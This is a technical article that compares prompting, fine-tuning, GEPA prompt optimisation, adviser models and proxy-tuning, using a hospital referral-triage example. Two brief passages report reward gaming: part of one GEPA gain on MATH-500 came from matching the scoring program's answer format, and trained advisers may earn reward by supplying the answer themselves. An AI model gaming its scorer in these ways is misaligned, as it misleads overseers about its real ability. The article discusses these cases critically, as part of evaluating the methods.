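The hospital department's prompted model agreed with the consultant on 74 letters, 12 more than the fine-tuned copy. Prompting is the baseline for both kinds of training because it uses the same labels, takes minutes to try, and works with closed models. The prompt has to be good, though, because a careless one makes training look better than it is. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that unoptimised prompts can make even comparisons between models misleading.

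### The same model with the same 16 examples

In early studies, prompted models often did better than fine-tuned ones on data unlike their examples. But most of those studies compared a very large prompted model, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with a far smaller fine-tuned one. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed this difference by using the same models and the same number of examples for both methods. They had seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that models that only look for shared words do badly.

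With 16 examples, fine-tuning roughly matched or beat prompting. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models beat the prompted ones by 8 to 12 points on HANS, while at 30 billion the two methods were within 2 points. However, the OPT models were poor at learning from prompts. Even the largest averaged only 61.7% on RTE, one of the datasets that supplied the examples, where guessing gets about half right. The fine-tuning results also depended on extra labels, because Mosbach and colleagues used full evaluation sets to choose which saved copy of each model to report. They found that 50 labels would be enough, but that is still about three times as many as the models trained on.

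### One fact learned each way

The two methods differ more clearly when the examples contain new facts. Suppose the department wants its model to know that "Dr Maya Okafor runs the falls clinic".

Fine-tuning the model on this sentence makes "falls clinic" more likely after "Dr Maya Okafor runs the", so the model can then answer "What does Dr Okafor run?" But the training never requires it to produce the doctor's name after reading about the clinic, so it may still get "Who runs the falls clinic?" wrong. If the department puts the sentence in the prompt instead, the model can answer either question because both names are in the text it is given.

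*The Reversal Curse* (2023) measured this difference using descriptions of invented people. A small GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on descriptions followed by names, gave the right name for a description 99.9% of the time but never the right description for a name. When the statement was in the prompt, a model of the same size reversed it correctly 97% to 100% of the time.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Gemini 1.5 Flash and put all 3,600 training examples in the prompt. The prompted model was nearly perfect at reversals. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero on four-option questions, well below chance, because it always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training.

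Prompted models were also much better than fine-tuned ones at simple deductions, though the fine-tuned models still beat chance. For example, given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, a model should conclude that all troff are yomp. In the hospital's case, a model that also knows the falls clinic is in Building C should be able to say where Dr Okafor works.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller when the facts were connected, covering 110 related categories, perhaps because related facts gave the fine-tuned model other ways to work out the answer. Both methods did badly on categories for which the data gave only the parent category. Model size also mattered, since prompting the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse than fine-tuning it on some questions, including deductions.

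Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and consequences, which they added to the training set. This largely removed fine-tuning's disadvantage, and the resulting models often beat prompting. For one fact about Dr Okafor, a sentence in the prompt is simpler. Generating extra data and fine-tuning on it makes more sense for a set of rules too long to include in every prompt.

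### From ten examples to a thousand

Mosbach and colleagues' models had a context window of only 2,048 tokens, too short for 32 RTE examples. Models with longer context windows can fit a whole small dataset in the prompt. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested this on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. With a version of Llama-2-7B that has an 80,000-token context window, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points.

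With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA fine-tuning. On most datasets, full fine-tuning gave the best result, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt. On the dataset with 151 labels, full fine-tuning never beat prompting with the same number of examples.

The prompted model seems to work largely by finding similar examples and using their labels. Accuracy hardly fell when Bertsch and colleagues stopped distant examples in the prompt from influencing one another. Choosing similar examples for each question also helped a lot when the prompt was short. On questions from bank customers, it raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt but only 4.9 with 1,500. These examples are chosen from a larger labelled set, so even a prompt with one example can depend on thousands of labels. Grouping examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points with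 1,169 examples in the prompt, so the department should mix its urgent and routine letters.

Adding more examples to the prompt can also lower accuracy. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse, steeply so beyond 900 examples. Bertsch and colleagues probably saw steadier gains because their tasks had many labels, so additional examples kept adding new information. The department has only three categories, so it may gain little from more than a few dozen letters.

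Lampinen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a model an invented way of transforming algebraic expressions. The prompted model did about equally well however many examples it had, while the fine-tuned one did worse with few examples and improved steadily with more.

Stronger models appear to need fewer examples in the prompt. On the 151-label task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B soon stopped improving with more examples. Part of their gain came from learning which labels were valid, which a list in the prompt could have provided. Bertsch and colleagues didn't fine-tune either model, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning would have improved them further.

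### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Labels can also improve the instructions in a prompt. Automatic prompt optimisation has software try different wordings and keep the ones that score well. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method in which a language model reads about its mistakes and rewrites the prompt. Suppose the department uses 50 letters for training and 50 for validation:

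1. GEPA takes a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the department's original, and runs it on three training letters.
2. The scoring software marks each reply and adds feedback in words, such as "The consultant marked this letter urgent."
3. A language model reads the prompt, the full replies and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt. It might add, "Treat unexplained weight loss as urgent, even if the referring doctor doesn't sound worried."
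4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three letters. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on all 50 validation letters and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the prompt.
5. The process repeats until the budget runs out, and GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation example, unless another prompt is at least as good on every example and better on some. Suppose prompt A is right on letters 1, 2 and 3, B on 3 and 4, and C on 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A gets the same letters right and one more, but keeps B because it may contain a lesson that A lacks. A is among the best on three letters and B on two, so GEPA revises A 60% of the time and B 40%. On four tasks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the highest average.

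### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several replies to the same question relative to one another. Both started from the same Qwen3-8B systems. They ran GRPO with LoRA for 24,000 attempts per task, each of which involved running the system on one example and scoring the result.

| Task | Training and validation examples | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
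|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 450 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 450 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 450 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 222 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 90 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
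| LiveBench-Math | about 245 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA led by 5.9 points on average, but 93% of its total lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its average lead was 0.7 points. For HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback identified the relevant articles that the search had missed, while GRPO received only a score. Using such feedback is an advantage, but one-word labels on referral letters provide much less of it. The consultant could provide more by writing a sentence to explain each label.

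The reinforcement learning may also have stopped too early. In the sail problem experiment, each training step used 1,024 attempts and scores rose for many hundreds of steps, so 24,000 attempts would have been enough for only 23 steps. Agrawal and colleagues did try full fine-tuning on a version of HoVer and found a similar gap. But reinforcement learning scored 6 points higher on AIME, the task whose 90 examples are closest in number to the department's 100 letters. That result is imprecise because the AIME test has only 30 problems, which the systems attempted five times each.

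GEPA also works on closed-weight models. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average on the same tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total cost of $86. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0, so an optimised prompt can sometimes transfer to another model.

### Tests of prompt optimisation in 2026

Later tests found smaller and less reliable gains. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), GEPA had the highest median gain of six prompt optimisers and improved six of eight models, but the weakest models stayed far behind. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no gain from four families of optimiser on strong reasoning models, and three of the five runs without a safeguard collapsed.

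In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA did raise a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to give only the boxed answer and to follow the answer key's conventions, such as writing exact values instead of decimals. Some of the gain therefore came from writing answers in a form the scoring program accepted, not from better mathematics.

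The best of many prompts can also win by luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested 36 prompts on CivilComments, a set of online comments, and measured accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that the best of 36 would gain by chance alone. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), the average gain shrank from 7.9 points on validation questions to 5.2 on new ones. Mitra and Mahmud also found that the number of correct answers could change by only one when as many as 17 answers had switched between right and wrong.

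The evidence on whether prompts transfer between models is also mixed. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used to develop it, but handwritten prompts did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The department should rerun its 100 letters whenever it changes models.

### Changing the prompt and the weights together

Reinforcement learning and prompt optimisation can use the same attempts at a problem. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) had the model attempt each training problem under several prompts. The scores updated the weights and ranked the prompts, so the prompts needed no separate validation set. The original model then reviewed the attempts made with the best prompt and revised that prompt.

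Combining prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning worked with strong models and small datasets. DeepSeek-v3.1 (671 billion parameters) trained on 100 problems and scored 60.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.3% after reinforcement learning alone. On a harder mathematics test, the combination scored 45.1% against 38.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained on 196 search questions and scored 48.6% against 44.2%. The AIME and search tests had only 30 and 64 problems, but the combination beat either method alone in every setting.

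Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternated GEPA with reinforcement learning in longer runs, mostly on Qwen3-8B. They fitted curves to the validation scores to estimate where each method would level off:

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | Alternating with GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Mathematics | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| Hard HoVer claims | 17.3 | 25.0 |

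The combination matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in as little as a third of the training steps. It also changed the model less, with a KL divergence up to 70% lower at the same score, probably because the prompt held lessons that training would otherwise have stored in the weights. After learning mathematics, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone failed almost completely to learn HoVer, while one trained with the combination learned it nearly as well as the original model did.

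If the department fine-tunes its model, the best prompt for the original model may not be the right one to use during or after training.

### What a prompt can't do

Examples in the prompt add to the price of every call. If a referral letter takes 400 tokens, a prompt with 50 example letters and one new letter takes 20,400. A tuned model would need only the new letter, which would cost as much as 600 ordinary tokens because Google charges one and a half times the base price for a tuned model. Even if repeated text cost only a tenth of the normal price, the prompt with examples would cost four times as much as the tuned model's prompt.

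Optimised instructions are usually shorter than a long list of examples, but they also grow during optimisation. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a prompt for checking a model's use of tools from 358 tokens to 1,599, with gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures. Shorter replies can make up for a longer prompt, as they did for the DeepSeek model on MATH-500, whose average reply fell from 1,104 tokens to 727.

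Keeping lessons from unrelated tasks in one prompt is also hard. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, finance and biology in turn, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after it rewrote the prompt for biology. Self-distillation ended at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. The department could avoid most of this problem by keeping a separate prompt for each task.

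Separate prompts won't supply a missing skill. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), the prompt optimizer GEPA modestly improved Qwen3-8B's rating at tic-tac-toe, mainly by making it repeat a few lines of play. Over 200 games against a simple opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6. The model's rating stayed well below that of a player that looks one move ahead, and the study concluded that closing the gap would require changing the weights.

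Instructions also fail to change some habits. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA, a prompt optimiser, to try to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions only when people had approved of them. With 1,000 training examples, 1,000 validation examples and about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA never found a prompt that beat the original. A better optimiser might have found one, so this result shows only that a large labelled set doesn't guarantee a useful instruction.

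## How much can a small trained helper improve a frozen strong model?

An optimised prompt gives a strong model the same instructions for every input, while a trained adviser can write new ones each time. In one experiment, an adviser trained on 75 tax cases raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on other cases from 67% to 86%. On other tasks, the gains from advisers have ranged from large to zero. Only one experiment also trained the strong model directly on the same examples, and direct training did better.

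### How an adviser learns from another model's answers

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Advisor Models. A small open-weight model reads the input and writes advice, the frozen strong model answers with that advice in its prompt, and software scores the answer. The score is the reward for training the small model with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA was compared with.

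Suppose the adviser can write only two notes about a letter that the consultant marked "urgent". One tells the strong model to weigh the symptoms, and the other tells it to consider the referring doctor's tone. At first the adviser picks each half the time. It writes eight notes, four of each, and the strong model answers "urgent" after three of the symptom notes and one of the tone notes. Each "urgent" earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. GRPO turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

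Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The symptom notes add up to +2 and the tone notes to −2. Suppose also that a single weight θ sets the probability p of writing the symptom note, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Each symptom note then contributes its advantage times (1 − p) to the gradient, and each tone note contributes its advantage times −p:

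gradient = [2 × (1 − 0.5) + (−2) × (−0.5)] / 8 = 0.25

With a learning rate of 1, θ rises from 0 to 0.25, which raises the probability of the symptom note from 50% to 56%. A real adviser has billions of weights and a far lower learning rate, so Asawa and colleagues went through their training sets 5 to 40 times.

The rewards are noisy because the strong model's answers are partly random. If a symptom note leads to the right answer 75% of the time, training still penalises the note the other 25%. Averaging the rewards from several answers to each note would reduce the noise, but Asawa and colleagues found this too expensive.

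### Tax returns, Kalamang and software bugs

The tax task gives the strong model a person's financial details and the filing instructions, and asks for the amount owed or refunded. The strong model makes a first attempt, the adviser comments on it, and the strong model revises its answer. The second task is to translate sentences from Kalamang, a language with very little written text, into English. The prompt includes translations of similar fragments. The chrF score measures how closely the characters match a reference translation, and a human expert scores 51.6.

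In the third task, an agent fixes bugs in a Python library, with new advice after every five actions. A failed fix earns nothing, and a successful one earns

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

so a fix in 14 steps earns 0.83 and a fix in 19 steps earns 0.76.

| Task and frozen model | Training / test examples | No adviser | GEPA | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
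| Tax, GPT-4.1 mini (% correct) | 75 / 25 | 64.8 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (chrF) | 200 / 50 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash (% fixed) | 56 / 49 | 61.2 | not tested | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash (average steps) | 56 / 49 | 19.1 | not tested | 13.7 | 14.4 |

An untrained adviser can hurt performance. On the tax cases, it lowered accuracy by 12.8 points, so about half of the 24.8 points gained in training only made up for that loss. On the bugs, the untrained adviser reduced the number of steps the most but caused more failures. Training restored the success rate and kept nearly all of the reduction in steps. Telling the agent to be efficient made no measurable difference. Before training, the adviser wrote long, general plans, but afterwards it might give a single search command to run first.

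The tax result is encouraging for someone with 100 examples, but imprecise, because a 12-point gain is only three of the 25 test cases. All the scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests that Asawa and colleagues ran each case five times. Repetition averages out the model's randomness but doesn't make up for having so few cases. The researchers also had only these 75 training and 25 test cases, which left none for choosing the number of passes.

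GEPA's tax score is oddly low, because GEPA keeps the original prompt in its pool and shouldn't end far below that prompt's score. GEPA did improve on the system with the untrained adviser, so Asawa and colleagues may have applied it to that system rather than to GPT-4.1 mini alone. If they did, the table doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 mini would do with an optimised prompt and no adviser.

A possible simpler explanation for some of the gains is that the adviser writes the answer itself. Advisor Models places no limits on the form of the advice, so an adviser can earn its reward this way. On Kalamang, a directly trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 42.4 without help, so a small model can learn to translate the language fairly well. GPT-4o mini may have been copying or polishing its adviser's translations. Asawa and colleagues don't report how well the trained advisers do on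 their own.

The hospital department would need that comparison because, with three categories, the adviser can write "mark this letter urgent". The strong model then adds cost but may not improve accuracy. To check, the department should have its trained adviser sort the held-out letters alone and see whether the score falls.

### Preferences that nobody stated

Asawa and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write reviews for five named users, each of whom preferred a particular length between 10 and 1,000 words. The adviser saw the user's name and the request, but not the preference. Its reward was

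reward = 1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)

After five passes through 450 examples, the average reward was 0.94 out of 1. An adviser for users with different preferred reading levels got 99.6% of reviews right. Another adviser, for students with different preferences for how math solutions are presented, scored 0.948 after training on 400 problems. GEPA and a method that writes a profile of each user barely improved on the original prompt.

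These preferences were easier to infer than the failure of the prompt optimisers suggests. If a 400-word review earns exactly 0.5, the user must want 200 words, so a short program could infer each user's preferred length from one or two scored reviews. The adviser's prompt also told it to think about length. Without that hint, its reward was only 0.75 after five passes, and it took up to 20 passes to reach 0.94.

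Even so, the adviser did better than a prompt that listed every user's preference. With 100 users and ten training examples for each, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 on its own, 0.63 with the list, and 0.85 with the adviser. The model apparently had trouble finding the right entry in the list and acting on it. Ordinary software could look up the user's name and insert only that user's preference, but Asawa and colleagues don't report trying this.

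In one case, the trained adviser recommended a review of about 8 to 10 words and then supplied a complete sentence as an example, which is close to writing the answer. For a user who wanted 1,000 words, it gave the length and a list of topics, so the strong model did most of the writing. Advice is more clearly useful when a short instruction can guide a long answer.

### Training an adviser or training the strong model

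These strong models are closed, so we can't tell from the experiments whether training them directly would have been better. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran one comparison with an open strong model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on translating Kalamang. They trained either the 7B model itself or a 3B adviser for it, with the same reinforcement learning settings and 20 passes through the training examples in both cases.

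| System | chrF |
|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 31.2 |
| Original 7B model with a trained 3B adviser | 39.0 |
| 7B model after direct reinforcement learning | 42.4 |

The adviser added 7.8 points and direct training added 11.2, so the adviser achieved about 70% of direct training's improvement. The directly trained 7B model also takes less compute to run, because no second model has to write advice before it answers.

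This comparison is fairer than the one in *Weak-for-Strong*, which compared a designer trained on rewards with a strong model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Here both options learned from the same rewards, and training the strong model directly worked better. One likely reason is that an adviser can affect the answer only through text, which the strong model may use incorrectly or not at all. Direct training can change how the model uses the translated fragments in its prompt.

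But this is a single task, with 50 test sentences and one pair of models. The adviser had fewer than half as many weights to train as the 7B model. Both scores were still rising when training stopped. The adviser's had risen steadily, while direct training had made most of its progress early, so longer runs might narrow the gap. The experiment also didn't include a 3B model trained to translate alone. If that model scored 39, the frozen 7B model would be contributing nothing. Asawa and colleagues didn't train an adviser for the directly trained 7B model either, so we don't know whether the two gains add together.

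On this task, switching to a stronger model worked slightly better than using the 200 examples to train either an adviser or the 7B model. GPT-5 scored 46.2 with no training, GPT-4o mini with its trained adviser scored 45.8, and the directly trained 7B model scored lower.

### Moving an adviser to another strong model

Asawa and colleagues trained each adviser with a cheap model and then, without further training, paired it with stronger ones:

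| Task | New strong model | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax (% correct) | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang (chrF) | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang (chrF) | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Bugs (average steps) | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Bugs (average steps) | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length (reward) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Gemini 3 Pro took 17% fewer steps with the trained adviser. The 24.6% given for it in the paper's abstract is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average fell from 19.1 steps to 14.4. Neither Gemini model fixed fewer bugs with the adviser.

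The Kalamang adviser added 12.7 points to GPT-4o mini's score but only 1.6 to GPT-5's. Most of what the adviser had learned was presumably redundant for GPT-5, which was already close to the human expert. On the tax cases, GPT-5.2 gained more than GPT-4.1 mini (18.4 points versus 12). A stronger model may be better at applying corrections, but 25 cases are too few to be sure the difference is real.

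An adviser can also have nothing to add from the start. Asawa and colleagues trained a 7B adviser to help GPT-4o mini with competition problems from MATH-500 and found no significant improvement after 20 passes. They concluded that the adviser couldn't learn anything about mathematics that GPT-4o mini didn't already know. In *Weak-for-Strong*, fine-tuning GPT-4o mini itself on MATH problems made no difference either.

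A frozen model keeps its other abilities, but irrelevant advice could still distract it. When Asawa and colleagues paired GPT-4o mini with advisers trained on review lengths and teaching styles, though, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 stayed essentially the same.

### Thousands of calls from a few hundred labels

Training an adviser takes few labels but many calls to the strong model. With 200 examples, 20 passes and eight pieces of advice per example, the strong model has to answer

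200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000

times. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, which is why they trained with cheap ones. The department's 100 letters would require 16,000 calls. Direct reinforcement learning needs about as many attempts, but the model making them is one that the department can run on rented hardware.

A more informative training signal could make better use of those calls. When an agent takes many steps, a single reward at the end doesn't show which piece of advice caused a failure. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds a second training signal. After a failed attempt, another model reads what happened and suggests corrections to the advice. A copy of the adviser that sees these corrections then teaches the one that doesn't, much as in self-distillation.

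Some corrections are a waste of training because they wouldn't change what the strong model does. Suppose an agent searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's ID number when booking. Advice to look up the number addresses the failure, while more detailed advice about searching doesn't. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues have the adviser calculate how likely the strong model's recorded response y was, with and without the advice it gave:

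c = (1/T) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | with advice) − log p(yₜ | without advice)]

T is the number of tokens in the response. If c is close to zero, the advice probably made little difference, so the software discards the correction. It keeps corrections for cases where the adviser gave no advice, because the comparison can't detect missing advice. The calculation uses the adviser's own probabilities, so it doesn't need extra calls or access to the strong model's probabilities.

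Discarding corrections can help because redundant ones dilute the useful ones. Suppose the adviser chooses between good and bad advice, and the teacher gives the good advice a probability of 80% (log-odds of 1.39) where the choice matters and 50% (log-odds of 0) where it doesn't. In a simplified model of the training, the adviser settles at the average of the teacher's log-odds. If half of the corrections are redundant, that average is 0.69, and the adviser gives the good advice 67% of the time. If only a fifth are redundant, it does so 75% of the time. The dilution gets worse as the adviser improves, because the adviser prevents more of the avoidable failures, so a larger share of the remaining failures are ones that advice can't affect.

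With 8B advisers for Gemini and Claude, *AdviSD* beat advisers trained only on rewards by 4.2 to 6.4 points on BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns. Across BFCL-v3 and a second benchmark, it also scored 2.5 to 4.9 points higher than a version that discarded the same number of corrections at random, so the choice of corrections mattered.

Supervised fine-tuning can train an adviser with far fewer calls. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) ran a frozen agent on each training input with four to nine strategies and recorded which worked best. A language model that could see the correct answer and the agent's attempts then wrote the advice that would have helped, and the adviser learned to write it from the input alone. This takes at most nine runs per example, compared with 160 in the Kalamang experiment. But the method builds its list of possible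 advice from the agent's past mistakes. Koyluoglu describes sorting notes on thousands of failures, and 100 letters can't provide that many.

An 8B adviser trained this way raised the score of a financial research agent from Samaya, Koyluoglu's employer, from 52.9% to 56.6% on a benchmark of 220 expert questions. The agent scored 56.0% without advice at a higher effort setting, so the adviser's main benefit was a 37% lower cost per question. In a simulated online shop, advice raised a 4B model's rate of fully successful purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%. Much of that advice copied the size and colour from the customer's request into a list of buttons to click, and a good prompt or a few lines of code might have done the same.

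Koyluoglu found that advisers learn general rules well, such as which reminder prevents which kind of mistake. They can supply a fact about a particular input only if the input contains it. An adviser for the referral letters could learn to point out unexplained weight loss, but it couldn't supply details of a blood test that isn't in the letter.

An untrained frontier model could write the advice instead, at no cost in labels. *RLPE* (2026) tested this for task prompts. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-3.5-9B to write prompts and compared the results with prompts from frontier models:

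| Benchmark | Untrained 9B | Trained 9B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 40.3 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 41.4 |
| BBEH (difficult reasoning) | 19.7 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| PlanBench (planning) | 22.3 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 58.1 |

Training more than doubled the 9B model's improvement over the baseline prompt on all three benchmarks, and the trained model wrote the best prompts on two of them. On the third, PlanBench, Claude Opus 5 wrote much better prompts without training, and GEPA also beat the 9B model, scoring 50.8. Before training a small model, the department should try having a frontier model write the advice.

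### Adding a small model's training to a large model's probabilities

Proxy-tuning, introduced by Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, is a decoding-time adjuster. It works on logits, the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Proxy-tuning adds the change in a small model's logits to those of the large model:

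p = softmax(s_large + s_tuned − s_untuned)

Suppose the department has fine-tuned a small model on its letters, and that each category is a single token:

| | "urgent" | "soon" | "routine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logits | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Tuned small model's logits | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Untuned small model's logits | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Combined logits | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Large model's probabilities | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
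| Combined probabilities | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the small model's logit for "urgent" by 1.5 and lowered the other two by 0.5. Applying the same shifts to the large model's logits changes the answer from "soon" to "urgent".

Proxy-tuning works well if both models need the same correction. If the small model marked too few letters as urgent before training and the large one didn't, proxy-tuning corrects a mistake the large model didn't make, and too many letters will be marked as urgent. A small model that has memorised its 100 letters will also pass on any false patterns it learned from them.

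In the best-known result, Liu and colleagues used the 7B version of Llama 2 to adjust the 70B version. The combination closed 88% of the gap between the original 70B model and Meta's own chat version of it. But the tuned small model was Meta's 7B chat model, the product of an enormous amount of training data, so this says nothing about small datasets. They also fine-tuned models themselves, on 88,000 trivia questions and on 7,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions:

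| Llama 2 model | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuned | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| 70B, original | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 63.1 | 67.9 |

Proxy-tuning nearly matched direct fine-tuning on trivia but fell 14 points short in mathematics. The proxy-tuned model also picked up the unusual format of the mathematics solutions, which only the small model had seen in training. On programming, using the larger model hardly helped. Proxy-tuning a 13B model with a 7B model specialised in Python gave 65.7% on one test, less than the 68.9% the Python model scored alone. Direct tuning of the 13B model gave 78.6%. On open-ended questions about common misconceptions, proxy-tuning beat direct tuning by 85.1% to 79.6% at 70B. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights unchanged may preserve more of its knowledge.

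Proxy-tuning doesn't always need all of the large model's logits. Liu and colleagues used it to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events and saw some benefit, even though they had access to only the five most likely tokens at each step. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applied the idea to bytes instead of tokens, which should remove the need for a shared vocabulary, and found that it improved Llama 3.1 models. However, the models whose full logits are available are mostly open-weight, so the department could fine-tune them directly. Proxy-tuning is therefore mainly useful when the department can run the large model but lacks the resources to train it, or when it wants to reuse one tuned small model with several large ones. Proxy-tuning also requires running three models for every token.

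Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre (2023), in *CombLM*, don't assume that the small model's lesson applies equally everywhere. They mix the two models' probabilities and learn how much weight to give each:

P = λ · P_small + (1 − λ) · P_large

The simplest version uses a single number for λ, but the version that worked most consistently uses a small neural network to set λ for each token, based on how uncertain the two models are. If the fine-tuned small model is confident and the large one is uncertain, λ can be close to 1. A weighted average can never give a token a higher probability than both models do, whereas proxy-tuning gives "urgent" in the table a higher probability than the large model's 24.5% and the tuned small model's 69.1%.

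The large model was OPT-30B, and the small one was OPT-1.3B fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Perplexity expresses a model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The large model had a perplexity of 20.37, the small one 17.00, and the combination 15.50. In translation between English and German or Czech, neither model averaged more than 53.6 on a quality score, while the best combination reached 56.8.

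Learning the mixture took little data. With the network that uses uncertainty, 100 passages of 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 15.51, almost the same as with 1,000 passages. A single fixed λ did equally well with 100 or 1,000 passages. Fine-tuning the small model took far more data. On Amazon reviews, it ran for 30,000 steps of 92,160 tokens, or about 2.8 billion tokens, and for translation it used around 2.5 million sentence pairs.

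With 100 one-word labels, the department has only 100 answer tokens to learn from. That might be enough to choose one λ for combining two existing models, as long as the department doesn't also use those letters to fine-tune the small model. The small model would look more reliable on letters it had memorised than it would be on new ones, so the fitted λ would give it too much weight.

### Coordinating several strong models

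A small model can also learn which strong model to use for each task. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published two such systems in December 2025. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model, the Conductor, to divide each problem into up to five steps. For each step, the Conductor picks one of seven models, writes its instructions, and decides which earlier answers it may see. The seven include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Unlike the designer in *Weak-for-Strong*, the Conductor writes a new workflow for every question.

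The Conductor trained with GRPO on 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. A plan the software couldn't read earned 0, a readable plan with a wrong answer earned 0.5, and one with the right answer earned 1. Training lasted 200 rounds, each with four questions and 64 plans per question. This adds up to 800 questions, less than one pass through the data, and 51,200 plans. At about three steps per plan, the strong models must have answered roughly 150,000 times.

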